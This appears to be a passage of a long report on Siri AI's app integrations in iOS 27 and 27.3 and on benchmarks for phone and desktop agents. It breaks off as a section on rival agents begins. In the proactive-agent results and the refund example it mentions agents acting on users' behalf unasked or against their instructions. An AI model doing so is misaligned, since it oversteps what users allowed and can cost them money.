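A developer who uses the name pdfu found private interfaces in iOS 27 and macOS 27 that could let other companies' models work inside Siri. Apple's own software can use these interfaces, but ordinary apps cannot. *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026) described two demonstrations on September 15.

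In the first, the user selects Anthropic's Claude from Siri's "Ask…" menu, where Apple so far offers only ChatGPT. Claude interprets the request and can return a result to Siri. When the user wants a reminder, Claude passes the request back to Siri, which creates it, so Claude does not act on the system directly. Claude can also do some things that Siri cannot, and in the demonstration it produced a CSV spreadsheet.

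Siri AI normally sends difficult requests to a model on Apple's servers. In the second demonstration, pdfu replaced that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The new model received the instructions that Apple gives to Siri's planner and descriptions of the available tools. It could then choose a tool and trigger an action on the device. The results went back to GPT-5.6, which used them to compose an answer that Siri presented in its usual voice. The user might not notice the difference, but the results can contain personal data, which would then reach another company's model.

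The second demonstration shows that Siri AI already has a planner and a set of tools, two of the components in the August advertisement, and that Apple kept them separate from the model. Although the demonstration has no direct connection with the planned agent, this separation means Apple could give a future agent a stronger model, its own or someone else's, without rebuilding the rest of Siri. Neither demonstration involved a task that continued after Siri answered.

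Apple had not opened either interface to the public by mid-September, and it may have built them for other reasons. Nicolas recalls a report from March that Apple wanted to open Siri to several AI services that users have installed. Some commenters on his article suspected that Apple was preparing for the EU's Digital Markets Act. Apple does let other developers use outside models, but only within their own apps. It lists a developer session on connecting an outside language model to its Foundation Models framework, a toolkit for building AI features into apps.

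On August 12 the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was approaching publishers about giving Siri AI access to current news and information. According to *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access* (Mendes, 2026), the proposed deals would run for several years and be worth up to nine figures. Apple proposed variable payments instead of a fixed fee.

These deals are reportedly meant to improve Siri's answers about current events. Mendes does not connect the talks with an agent, though an agent that prepared a news summary every Monday could use the same material. News articles would not help with the refund, which depends on the user's own mail and on the shop.

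## What Siri can already do in apps, and what is due before iOS 28

Apple has made more visible progress on operating apps than on the other three capabilities reported for the planned agent. Siri AI could act in some apps when Apple released it in September 2026, and the test versions of iOS 27.3 let developers offer it almost any action. Both features depend on the App Intents framework, so an agent in iOS 28 would probably use it too.

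### How Siri AI acts in an app

Siri AI uses an app by choosing from actions that the app's developer has written, rather than by finding and pressing buttons as a person would. According to *App Intents*, Apple's reference page for the framework of the same name, developers mainly define app intents, which are actions such as playing an album, and app entities, which are the data those actions use, such as songs and albums. When the developer builds the app, Apple's tools generate a description of both, which Siri uses to identify what the app offers.

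A restaurant booking app could declare an action called "book a table", with the restaurant, date, time and number of guests as inputs. Its entities would be restaurants and reservations. In *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a session from Apple's June 2026 developer conference, the engineer Dan Niemeyer explains that the developer specifies what kind of thing each entity is, how to identify it and which properties matter.

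Siri's language model matches the user's request to one of the declared actions. Before iOS 27.3, the action had to follow an app schema, a template that Apple has written for a common action such as sending a message. The schema specifies the inputs, so the developer only has to connect it to the app's code. Apple groups the schemas into domains, including mail, photos and messages.

Siri then fills in the inputs. Some are in the request itself, such as "Saturday at seven", and others come from personal context. Apps can add their entities to an index that Siri searches by meaning instead of exact words, so a user who asks for messages about movies also gets those that only mention a film's title. But a booking app can't index every free table in a city, because the list is long and changes by the minute. In such cases Siri passes the user's words to the app, which does the search.

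Siri can also take inputs from the screen. If the developer has linked each restaurant on a results page to its entity, the user can say "book this one" without naming it. Siri asks the user for any missing inputs. The app then runs its own code with them and returns a result, often without appearing on the screen.

Siri does not ask for confirmation before every action. In Apple's demonstration, a user dictates a message for a sample chat app, and the app sends it straight away. But a developer who adopts the schema for sending messages must also adopt the one for drafting them, or Apple's tools will not build the app. Siri then has a draft to show when confirmation is necessary. Developers can also request confirmation in their own actions. Apple's *App Intents updates*, a list of changes to the framework, describes a way to prompt the user before a sensitive or destructive action on something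 that other people share or can see, such as deleting a shared album.

### A restaurant booking in eight steps

Suppose Maya has texted a friend that she loved a restaurant called Lucia. The friend has a booking app that supports the new features in iOS 27.3. The app and the conversation are invented, but the steps follow Apple's documentation.

1. The user says, "Book the place Maya recommended for two on Saturday at seven, and text her the details." *(The user speaks.)*
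2. Siri searches the user's messages and finds the name Lucia in Maya's text.
3. Siri selects the booking app's "book a table" action and takes the date, the time and the number of guests from the request.
4. The booking app receives the name Lucia and finds two branches. Siri asks which one the user means. *(The user speaks.)*
5. The app finds a free table. The restaurant charges $20 for missed bookings, so the developer has programmed the action to ask for confirmation. *(The user approves.)*
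6. The app books the table and returns the reservation to Siri, including the address and the time.
7. Siri passes these details to Messages, which drafts a text to Maya. Siri may show the draft before sending it. *(The user approves, if asked.)*
8. Messages sends the text. Siri reports that it has done both things, and the task ends.

The result moves from one app to another between steps 6 and 7, which Apple calls content transfer. The booking app describes the reservation in a standard form that is the same whichever app receives it. The receiving app can match the content to something it already has or create something new. Messages would match the name Maya to a contact, while a calendar app would create an event for Saturday evening.

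The user speaks or approves up to four times. If Lucia had only one branch and didn't charge for missed bookings, the user might only need to make the request. Either way, Siri would finish the task within a minute or two, while the user waits.

### What iOS 27.3 adds for other companies' apps

The schemas left out many app actions. In June, the developer zulfishah asked in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* whether the new Siri could use an app's actions for creating a tag and attaching it to a contact, since the schemas seemed to cover only a narrow set of activities.

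*Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) reports that Apple removed this restriction in a developer preview that came with the first iOS 27.3 betas on November 3. According to Apple's announcement, quoted in *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers* (Tsai, 2026), Siri AI can now carry out "any custom action you've built", such as checking a delivery, booking a reservation or placing an order. Siri can also find any entity that an app adds to the index, including those that fit no schema. The developer with the tags could therefore declare "create tag" as it is.

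Users will also have to name the app less often. Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, whom Tsai quotes, gives the example of a taxi app that shows a ride's progress on the lock screen. If the user says "change the ride address", Siri can work out which app to use.

An app can still offer only a limited number of actions, about 40 according to TWiT.tv's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), an AI-written summary of a podcast. That is plenty for a booking app, but a professional photo editor has hundreds of commands, so its developer would have to choose which ones to include.

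### Skills

Apple introduced skills for requests that need several actions in the right order. A skill is a set of written instructions that a developer includes in the app. AiSeek's *iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026) calls this the "App Skills framework", but skills are not a separate framework. Apple's announcement calls them just "skills", and Apple documents them as part of App Intents.

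A skill is a text file in Markdown, a simple format for adding headings and lists to plain text. The booking app might include one called "Plan a group dinner":

- Ask how many people are coming and whether anyone has allergies.
- Search for restaurants that have a table of that size.
- Show the user three options before booking.
- If the chosen time is full, offer the nearest times before and after it.
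- After booking, offer to send the details to the guests.

Federico Viticci of MacStories examined the code of the iOS 27.3 beta to see how Siri uses such files. According to the passages that Tsai quotes, the part of Siri AI that Apple's code calls the "agentic planner" first receives only the name and a short description of each available skill. If a skill seems to fit the request, the planner loads its full instructions and can then receive either the skill's result or a follow-up question for the user. Loading instructions only when needed limits the text the model has to process for each request, since a phone with eighty apps might hold several hundred skills.

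Apple included three of its own skills in the first beta, one of which covers selecting and editing text in Notes. Viticci also reports that Apple supports an existing open format for skill files. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith points out that other agents, such as Claude or Codex, could use the same instructions, so what a developer writes for Siri could be useful in those agents too.

Skills make Siri more capable but less predictable than single actions do. The "book a table" action is program code that runs the same way every time. The group dinner skill is text that a language model reads and follows, and the model might skip the question about allergies or show two options instead of three. Developers can limit the effects of such mistakes by putting important safeguards into the actions. If the booking action requires confirmation, Siri can't skip this step by misreading the skill.

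Skills matter for the planned agent because they let Siri follow a procedure with several steps. For refunds, a shop could write a skill that covers finding the order, checking the date and opening a complaint. The word "agentic" in Apple's code is weaker evidence for such an agent, because it describes a planner that chooses tools within one request, and nothing Viticci lists would start the planner again a week later.

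### When users will get these features

Apple had not released iOS 27.3 to the public by early December, and that release alone won't bring the new integrations to other companies' apps. According to Levytam's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026), developers can test the integrations internally for now and can submit apps that use them to the App Store from spring 2027. EconoTimes likewise expects customers to get them within a few months (*Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems*, 2026). Until spring, ordinary users can't download apps with the custom actions or skills, and other companies' apps have to rely on the older schemas.

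Levytam's account supports Rechsteiner and 송 in the disagreement over which apps gain new controls in spring 2027, because App Store submissions are for other developers' apps. Apple is also giving Siri more control of Apple's own apps before spring. The first iOS 27.3 beta contains the Notes skill, and Levytam's site, iClarified, reported new Siri controls for Safari in the same round of betas.

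AppleInsider's headline gives spring as the date for Apple's own apps, which could still be right if Apple plans more controls for them. The outlet noted that Siri could already handle some tasks for users of the iOS 27.3 beta, so the headline must refer to something beyond those. More photo editing would be a natural addition. In June, Apple used "apply a cinematic filter to this photo" as an example of what people might ask Siri to do, and photo apps offer many other edits. Managing browser tabs would build on the new controls in Safari. Apple has not announced either feature for spring.

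Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) lists other restrictions on the preview: limits in the European Union, daily limits on use and future charges for expanded use. The daily limits hardly matter to someone who books a table twice a week, but an agent that checked twenty standing tasks every hour would make 480 checks a day and could soon reach them. The EU limits also affect developers. Rui Carmo, whom Tsai quotes, found Apple's announcement "vaguely insulting" because he has no prospect of using Siri AI on an iPhone there.

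Most of the developers Tsai quotes were pleased, and at least one, Greg Pierce, had not expected Siri AI to support App Intents in this way before the next developer conference, in June 2027. Apple evidently does not save all major changes to Siri for its yearly releases, so parts of the planned agent could appear in updates to iOS 27.

### What developers and users can withhold

Developers choose which data Siri can access and which functions it can call, according to AiSeek, an automated summary. This fits the framework's design, in which Siri can use only the actions and entities that a developer declares. A banking app could let Siri read the balance but not transfer money. Developers can also select individual properties for the search index. The booking app might make restaurant names searchable but leave out guests' notes about their allergies.

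Developers have less precise control over actions. An action that a developer declares for Siri can also appear in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations. Anders Borum, another developer whom Tsai quotes, wants to offer some actions only to Siri AI, because actions that suit a language model are not always convenient for people building shortcuts.

Users can block Siri from searching particular apps, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*. In tests of a July beta, Siri asked for permission before it read data from another company's app.

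A developer's refusal to declare an action can also work against the user. A shop earns money from orders, so it has an obvious reason to let Siri place them, but it has much less reason to declare an action for claiming an overdue refund. If it declares only the ordering action, Siri could buy shoes in the shop's app but would have to write an email to claim a refund for an earlier pair.

### Hands-on tests

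Reviewers have liked Siri AI, mostly for finding things. After a month with the beta, Christoffel (2026) concluded in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* that it met all his main expectations. Engadget was more reserved, calling it "practical but plain". In July, 9to5Mac's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* collected early attempts to use the third iOS 27 beta with electric cars.

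| Tested by | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engadget | Find the last-watched episode of the series *Black Clover* by typing its name | Siri found it in the streaming app Crunchyroll |
| Engadget | Find messages about deliveries in Apple's Mail | Siri found them |
| Engadget | Find messages about deliveries in the Gmail app | Siri did not find them |
| Two users cited by 9to5Mac | Read a Tesla's battery level through Tessie, an app from another company | Siri asked for permission, then gave the level |
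| 9to5Mac | Read a Tesla's battery level through Tesla's own app | This did not appear to work |
| Fernando Silva of 9to5Mac | Read the battery level of his own electric car | Siri could not do it |

In the two clearest comparisons of the same task in different apps, Siri could find delivery messages in Mail but not in Gmail, and read a Tesla's battery level through Tessie but not through Tesla's app. The language model could presumably do both tasks, so the failures probably came from what Gmail and Tesla's app made available to Siri. Incomplete indexing could also explain the Gmail result, since Engadget found that a phone can take several days to index its contents after the update.

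The Gmail result would matter for the refund, because Siri can't find the shop's promise to return the money within ten days if the messages are in an app it can't search. The user could work around this by adding the same account to Apple's Mail, but someone who doesn't know about the problem might conclude that the shop never wrote.

These tests used pre-release versions, before the custom actions in iOS 27.3 arrived. Cult of Mac found at the time that access to other companies' apps worked with only a couple of electric-car apps. The tasks in the table also all involve finding information, not changing anything. Success at them is only a rough guide to how well Siri would book a table, because a wrong booking costs money and is more serious than a wrong battery level.

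### Why declared actions are predictable but limited

An agent can also operate an app through its screen. To book a table this way, it has to find the date field, scroll to the right month, select Saturday, close any advertisement that appears and recognise the button that completes the booking. If the developer redesigns the page, the agent has to work out the new layout.

A declared action avoids these difficulties. The booking app receives a restaurant, date, time and number of guests, and its code handles them the same way whatever the screen looks like. The app can reject a booking for zero guests before acting on it. Developers can also test the action on its own. Apple recommends checking the code without Siri first, then trying the action in Shortcuts, checking the data in Spotlight, and testing the whole request with Siri. This lets developers tell whether a fault lies in the app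 or in Siri's understanding of the request.

Siri can still misunderstand the request. "Book a table for seven" could mean seven o'clock or seven guests, and the app would accept either, so if Siri guesses wrong, the app will make the wrong booking. Users would catch the mistake if they read a confirmation that stated both the time and the number of guests.

The bigger drawback is that Siri can only use apps whose developers take part. Each developer has to write, test and update the actions. Many small restaurants take bookings only through their own website or by phone, so Siri cannot book them through a booking app's declared actions. The computer use mentioned in Apple's November job advertisement could help in such cases, but the agent would then be more reliable in some apps than in others.

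### How Siri AI compares with the planned agent

With iOS 27.3, Siri AI comes close to the planned agent within a single request, but it falls short when a task takes longer than the conversation.

| Reported capability | Siri AI with the iOS 27.3 betas | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operating apps and services | Runs declared actions and passes results between apps | Access to apps that declare nothing |
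| Keeping track of goals | Recalls earlier conversations when the user asks | Goals that stay active between conversations |
| Working out next steps | Combines declared actions, with skills as a guide | Steps that no developer declared |
| Carrying out long tasks alone | Lets an app finish a long action in the background | A way to resume the task later, and recovery from failure |

If Lucia has no tables left on Saturday, a person might ask Siri to watch for a cancellation and book the table if one comes up. Siri AI has nearly all the actions it needs for this standing task, since the booking app can search for tables and book them. But Siri stops after reporting that the restaurant is full.

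**Storing goals between conversations.** Siri would have to store the request, including the date, the number of guests and when to give up, such as Saturday at six. Apple's June changes to App Intents include a way to identify the same piece of data on several devices, so a person can start a task on an iPhone and continue it on a Mac, but they still have to continue it themselves.

**Work in the background.** Something has to start Siri again every few minutes to search for a table. In June, Apple added a type of long-running action that lets an app keep working in the background and report its progress. This suits a job such as exporting a video, which the app starts at once and finishes some minutes later. It would not suit a search that lasts until Saturday, because the system can end an action that has run out of time. A post on Apple's developer forum, *App Intents — exposing conversational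 and agentic actions to Siri AI*, raised this problem by asking how Siri handles actions that return a result seconds or minutes later.

Developers can solve part of this themselves. If the booking app declares a "join the waiting list" action, Siri can run it once, and the booking company's servers will check for a free table. The user gets the same result without an agent. But this only works when a company has anticipated the wait and wants to handle it. A shop, for example, is unlikely to offer an action that checks whether it pays refunds on time.

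**Steps that no developer declared.** Siri can combine actions in ways their developers did not plan, for example by sending a reservation to Maya, but it can't take an action that no developer has declared. If the restaurant's website takes bookings that the app doesn't, a person would try the website, but Siri AI would need computer use to fill in the form there.

**Recovery after failure.** An app can report to Siri that it lacks a permission, that the user has to do something, or that the action has failed permanently. The first two require the user to act, and the third ends the attempt, so Siri has to find any alternative itself. A skill can help with problems the developer anticipated, as in the group dinner example, which suggests offering other times. Apple also lets developers make an action reversible, so that Siri could cancel the reservation if the user changes plans. An agent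 working alone would have to detect that it had booked the wrong branch of Lucia, then decide whether to cancel before the $20 charge applies.

Approval also becomes harder when the user is absent. In the example, the booking app asks for confirmation because of the charge. If a table opens up at 3 a.m. and Siri waits for the user to wake up, someone else may take it. The user would have to approve the booking in advance, with conditions such as "any table between six and eight, and no deposit above $20". Apple's existing confirmations apply to one action at the moment it runs, so the planned agent would need a new kind of permission for later actions.

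## How well agents operate apps and finish long tasks in tests

The planned agent would need computer use to operate websites and apps that declare no actions for Siri. Researchers have tested many other agents on this kind of work. By August 2026, the best agents completed more tasks than people did on a standard desktop test, but agents have done much worse on long tasks and on iPhone tasks that involve several apps.

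### The computer-use loop

An agent operates a screen by repeating a short cycle. Suppose it has to book a table in December on a restaurant's website:

1. It reads the screen, which shows a calendar for November.
2. It decides on one action, tapping the arrow that leads to the next month.
3. It acts. Ordinary software turns the model's choice into a tap at that point on the screen.
4. It checks the result by reading the screen again. If the calendar shows December, the tap worked. If an advertisement has covered the page, the agent has to close it first.
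5. It repeats the cycle until the website confirms the booking or the agent gives up.

The agent can read the screen from an image or from a list of elements supplied by the operating system. With an image, the model has to recognise each button and estimate its position. The list gives the name, current value and position of each button and text field, so the agent can tap a button such as "Next month" by name and avoid tapping just outside it.

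iPhones give outside developers this list only through a testing tool that requires a Mac, as Jang, Woodside and colleagues explained in *iOSWorld* (2026). Another company's agent on an iPhone would therefore have to work from images. Apple controls the operating system and could presumably give its own agent the list.

### What an agent has to store over several days

The agent can book the restaurant in one run of the loop, but the refund for the shoes takes two weeks, during which the agent stops and starts many times. It has to store what it is waiting for, when to check again and what the user has allowed (for example, sending reminders but not accepting store credit), in addition to the goal, the facts it has found and a record of its actions.

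A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent can't keep rereading everything. Coding agents have usually replaced older material with a summary, and each summary can lose a detail. After several summaries, the agent might still have the due date but not the user's instruction to refuse store credit. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes another method for the coding agent Codex. The model keeps notes and can search the earlier text for anything they omit.

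Stored facts can also go out of date while the agent is inactive, so it has to check them again before it acts.

### Apple's research on agents that use screens

Since 2024, Apple's researchers have published work on models that read screens. The first Ferret-UI model interpreted Android and iPhone screens, and Ferret-UI 2 extended this to other platforms. In *Ferret-UI Lite*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) built an agent small enough to run on the user's device. It has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. They wanted it to respond quickly, protect privacy and work with a poor connection.

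The model receives a screenshot, the user's goal and a record of its past actions. It writes a short plan and then one action. To find small buttons, it estimates a position, crops the image around it and estimates the position again in the enlarged crop.

Yang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. It first learned to imitate examples, some recorded by people and about 17,000 generated with other AI models. Some of the generated examples included mistakes and ways to recover from them. The model then practised with rewards. When the correct action was a tap, it earned one point for choosing to tap and up to one more for where it tapped. A tap on the centre of the correct button earned the full extra point, and a tap at the midpoint of the button's right edge earned three-quarters of it.

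| What the model had to do | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find an item on a phone, web or desktop screen | ScreenSpot-V2 | 91.6% |
| Find an item on a high-resolution desktop screen | ScreenSpot-Pro | 53.3% |
| Carry out a single step described in detail | Android Control | 86.6% |
| Choose and carry out the next step, given only the overall goal | Android Control | 68.9% |
| Complete a whole task on a simulated Android phone | AndroidWorld | 28.0% |
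| Complete a whole desktop task within 50 steps | OSWorld-Verified | 19.8% |

In Apple's 2025 tests, the model could usually find the right button on an ordinary screen, but it completed fewer than a third of whole tasks. Other small models have since done much better. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which reran several agents on AndroidWorld, found that GUI-Owl-1.5-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, completed 67.2% of the tasks. Running an agent that operates apps on the iPhone itself therefore looks more feasible for 2027 than Apple's result suggests.

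Apple has also studied which on-screen actions have serious consequences. For *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held workshops with experts to classify the effects of actions in mobile apps, including risky and irreversible ones. They then collected examples and tested whether language models could classify them. The models reasoned better when given the researchers' categories but were still unreliable on the subtler cases.

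When an agent operates a website, it has to recognise which buttons need the user's approval, because websites don't mark them. A button labelled "Continue" might open the next page or charge the user $20. An app that declares its actions can instead request confirmation itself.

Newer models appear to be safer at operating computers. On OpenAI's internal test of computer-use safety, where lower scores are better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.0%. OpenAI ran the comparison without the protections it normally adds to its products.

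### Results on Android phones and desktop computers

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated Android phone, and a program checks whether the agent completed each one. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a desktop computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. According to gentic.news, these tasks involve files, spreadsheets, creative apps and settings, and humans score 72.4%. The current version of OSWorld-Verified dates from July 2025, when a rebuild fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks.

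Scripts score the desktop tasks by their results. In the tests that *PACT* (2026) reports, the agent had up to 100 steps, and a task counted as a success only if it received a full score. An agent that filled in a spreadsheet correctly but saved it under the wrong name would probably fail.

An agent narrowly passed the human score on OSWorld-Verified in December 2025, with 72.6%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results up to August 7, 2026. By that date, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of the tasks, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 a year earlier. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can write code as well as use the screen, had reached 90.2%.

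The best scores on AndroidWorld are similar, though they vary more between reports. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reported 82.6% for its own agent in July and 80.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1. Other developers' figures have been hard to reproduce. FinalRun's developer published a score of 97.4% for the agent, but the agent completed 71.6% of tasks in the *AndroidFlux* rerun. The highest score in those reruns was 81.9%, for an agent that used a Gemini model.

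An agent's score also depends on how it controls apps. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 56.0% of AndroidWorld in the *HyMobileAgent* comparison. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), the same model controlled the phone with typed commands instead of taps and completed 71.8%. However, 13 of the 116 tasks require the screen. Apple's November advertisement mentions both methods, so its agent might use commands where they work and the screen elsewhere.

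### A test on simulated iPhones

The most relevant benchmark for Siri, by Jang and colleagues, runs on a simulated iPhone. They built 26 apps that resemble popular ones, including banking, chat and restaurant booking apps, and filled them with data for an invented user, Jordan Avery. The data match across apps, so if Jordan orders a burrito, the charge appears in the bank app and the receipt in Mail.

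Human annotators completed all 133 tasks in the benchmark by hand to make sure they were possible. The agent gets up to 50 steps. A language model then judges from the screenshots, actions and final answer whether the agent succeeded. Its verdict matched that of human reviewers in 89% of the 128 runs they checked.

The best overall result came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Images only | Images and element list |
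|---|---|---|---|
| Within one app | 27 | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| Across two to eight apps | 60 | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Working out the user's habits from the data | 46 | 8.7% | 54.3% |
| All tasks | 133 | 26.3% | 51.9% |

The element list came with other tools, including one that opens an app directly. Opus completed some tasks only with this extra access, and in about 70% of them the image-only version had trouble on the home screen or while switching apps. Apple could give its agent the same access, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to what a Siri agent with this model could do.

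One task was to order food and then post an update in a work chat. With images alone, Opus reached the checkout but spent its remaining steps trying to press a small payment control and never opened the chat. It completed the task in 22 steps when it had the extra access.

Running out of steps accounted for 51% of the leading models' failures with the element list. In another 23%, the agent had done most of the work but stopped too early. Opus completed 17 of the 29 tasks that involved Mail but only 3 of the 17 that involved the restaurant booking app. Many tasks use several apps, so the booking app may not have caused all of those failures.

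Good desktop scores evidently don't guarantee good results on an iPhone. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, above the human score, according to OpenAI figures reported by DevStyleR. On the simulated iPhone, the same model completed 39.8% of the tasks with the element list and 20.3% without it. The stricter step limit on the iPhone test explains part of the difference between the desktop and iPhone scores. The models tested were also from early 2026, and later ones would probably do better.

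Jang and colleagues also gave one weaker model, Qwen3.5, a set of structured tools for each app, similar to the declared actions that Siri AI uses. Its success rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8%. This suggests that the planned agent should use an app's declared actions and operate the screen only when there are none.

### Deciding when to act without a request

Gurman's post described an assistant that could "proactively manage tasks". To do this well, an agent has to judge whether the user wants help. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement on 143 tasks. Three of the paper's authors work at Apple.

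In one example, a user has a half-finished shopping list when a roommate messages that they are out of soap. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list. The agent watches the user's actions and notifications, but at first it can only read information. If it finds a way to help, it sends a proposal, and it can make changes only after the user accepts.

Another language model plays the user. This simulated user has to move through the apps screen by screen and sees only shortened notifications. The agent can read the full messages and call any app's functions directly, so the test doesn't measure whether it can find buttons on a screen.

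The best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each succeeded in about 42% of runs. Claude made proposals on 12.8% of its turns, and the simulated user accepted 78.2% of them. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals but succeeded less often. Some proposals came too early; for example, an agent might suggest scheduling a meeting before the user had opened the email requesting the meeting.

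Models small enough for a phone did much worse. The best of the three, Qwen 3 4B, succeeded in 18.5% of runs, although the user accepted 63.7% of its proposals. It often identified what the user needed but failed to carry it out. Nathani and colleagues suggest using a small model on the device to spot opportunities and a larger model on a server to do the task once the user accepts. They have not tested this combination, but it would suit Apple, which already divides Siri AI's work between the device and Private Cloud Compute.

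*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which has one co-author from Apple, tested similar judgement on a simulated Android phone, where the agent also had to operate the screen. In 64 of the 192 tasks, the agent received no instruction. It might be given only a log of the user's past behaviour and the fact that the user had arrived at the office. It should then order coffee, ask first or do nothing, depending on the user's routine.

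Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, completing about 44 of these 64 tasks. In 60% of its failures, it acted when it should have left the user alone, and in 20% it missed a chance to help. Some other models acted too rarely. The largest Qwen3.5 model was the best at staying silent when no action was needed, but it acted in only 31.8% of the cases where it should have.

Vague requests, such as "order lunch for me today", were also difficult because the agent had to work out the user's preferences from the log or ask about them. Claude succeeded on 44.2% of the harder tasks of this kind. Two-thirds of its failures on personal requests came from asking too few questions, so an agent that never interrupts the user may get these requests wrong.

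### Why small errors matter more in long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing a 20-step task, assuming the steps are independent and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task.

Agents can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five of them, only one step in a hundred leaves a lasting error. The chance of completing a 20-step task is then 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%.

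| Errors the agent repairs | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Two in three | 71% | 43% | 19% |
| Four in five | 82% | 61% | 37% |

To complete 80% of its 100-step tasks, the agent could afford only about one lasting error in 450 steps.

In *AndroidFlux*, the four agents with published figures started from the point of a first error and recovered in 39% to 68% of 80 cases. Repairing four errors in five would be better than any of these results. The best of them is close to the middle row of the table.

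The steps in a real task are not independent, however. If the agent stores the wrong due date for the refund, every later step that uses the date will also be wrong. Checking doesn't always help, because a model that misread "March 14" as "March 11" may misread it again. Agents can also get stuck. In one of the iPhone tests, Qwen3.5 made the same swipe 38 times in a row.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it would complete about 48% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, and most of its failures would be in the harder half.

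The results of Nathani and colleagues, who gave each agent every task four times, follow this pattern. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, Claude's 42% success rate would mean that it completed about 3% of the tasks in all four runs and 89% at least once. The actual figures were 18.2% and 60.8%. Retrying therefore helps less than this calculation suggests, because Claude failed some tasks every time.

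The iPhone results also show more failures on long tasks than length alone would predict. Opus completed 81.5% of the single-app tasks with the element list, in about 16 steps on average. At the same error rate per step, it would have completed about 62% of the multi-app tasks, which took 38 steps, but it completed only 36.7%. The 50-step limit probably caused some of the additional failures, and carrying information between apps may be harder than working within one.

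Counting the steps in a standing task can overstate the risk. An agent that looks for the shop's email every morning for two weeks adds 14 checks, but if it misses the email on Tuesday, it can still find it on Wednesday.

### Tests of long tasks

OSWorld 2.0 is a newer desktop benchmark with much longer tasks, on which agents may take up to 500 steps. Its partial score gives credit for each part of a task the agent completes. Its strict score counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026).

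An agent's partial and strict scores can be far apart. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7%. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, has a partial score of 73.0% and a strict score of 28.25%. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, so the two agents' scores are not directly comparable.

A user who wants a refund cares about something like the strict score. An agent that found the order, worked out the due date and wrote a good complaint, but never sent it, would have completed three of the four steps without getting the money back.

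Long tasks also take time and money. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sai costs $15.70 per task. Apple would need a much cheaper agent to include such tasks with every iPhone.

Forty minutes of continuous work is different from a two-week standing task that is mostly waiting. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) comes closer to such a task, with ten scenarios that each cover seven to ten simulated days. In one, the agent prepares a new flight booking while the user sleeps, gets approval in the morning, books the flight and later returns to other work it had put off. In some scenarios, a need has already gone away and the agent should do nothing about it. In the refund example, the agent should drop the complaint if the money arrived overnight.

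Such tests are still rare. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark may not cover tasks that last several days.

### What the tests leave out

Most benchmarks avoid real accounts because results must be repeatable and mistakes must not harm anyone. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), for example, has 557 tasks in simulated copies of 17 apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and Uber Eats. An agent on a real phone would also encounter expired passwords, security codes and fraud checks. A shop's website might log it out while it waits for the user to enter a code.

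The test apps also stay the same from one run to the next. A real shop can move its returns button between the agent's visits, so the agent can't rely on a stored sequence of taps.

Results on physical phones can be much lower. The *HyMobileAgent* model that scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld completed 42.0% of the tasks in its developers' own test on physical phones. The two tests used different tasks, so the switch to physical phones may not explain the whole drop.

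Success rates also don't measure the load on the phone. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, and the user's apps need memory at the same time. A 40-step task means running the model at least 40 times, usually on a new image, which uses battery power. Apple could move this work to its servers, but it would have to send them the contents of the screen.

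The tests' most serious omission is payments and other irreversible actions. Jang and colleagues reset the simulated iPhone before every task, which undoes any payment to the wrong person. They warn that their results don't show that an agent is ready for real users, and they recommend that agents ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. A success rate also counts all failures equally. An agent scores zero whether it leaves a complaint unsent or accepts store credit against the user's wishes. The user can still send the complaint, but may not be able to undo the agreement with the shop.

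## What agents already in use show about errors, permissions and competition

Researchers' tests mostly leave out real accounts and payments, but several companies already offer agents that handle both. The closest rivals to the planned agent are Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet, Google's Tasks and Elon Musk's Grok Bot.

### What the rival agents offer

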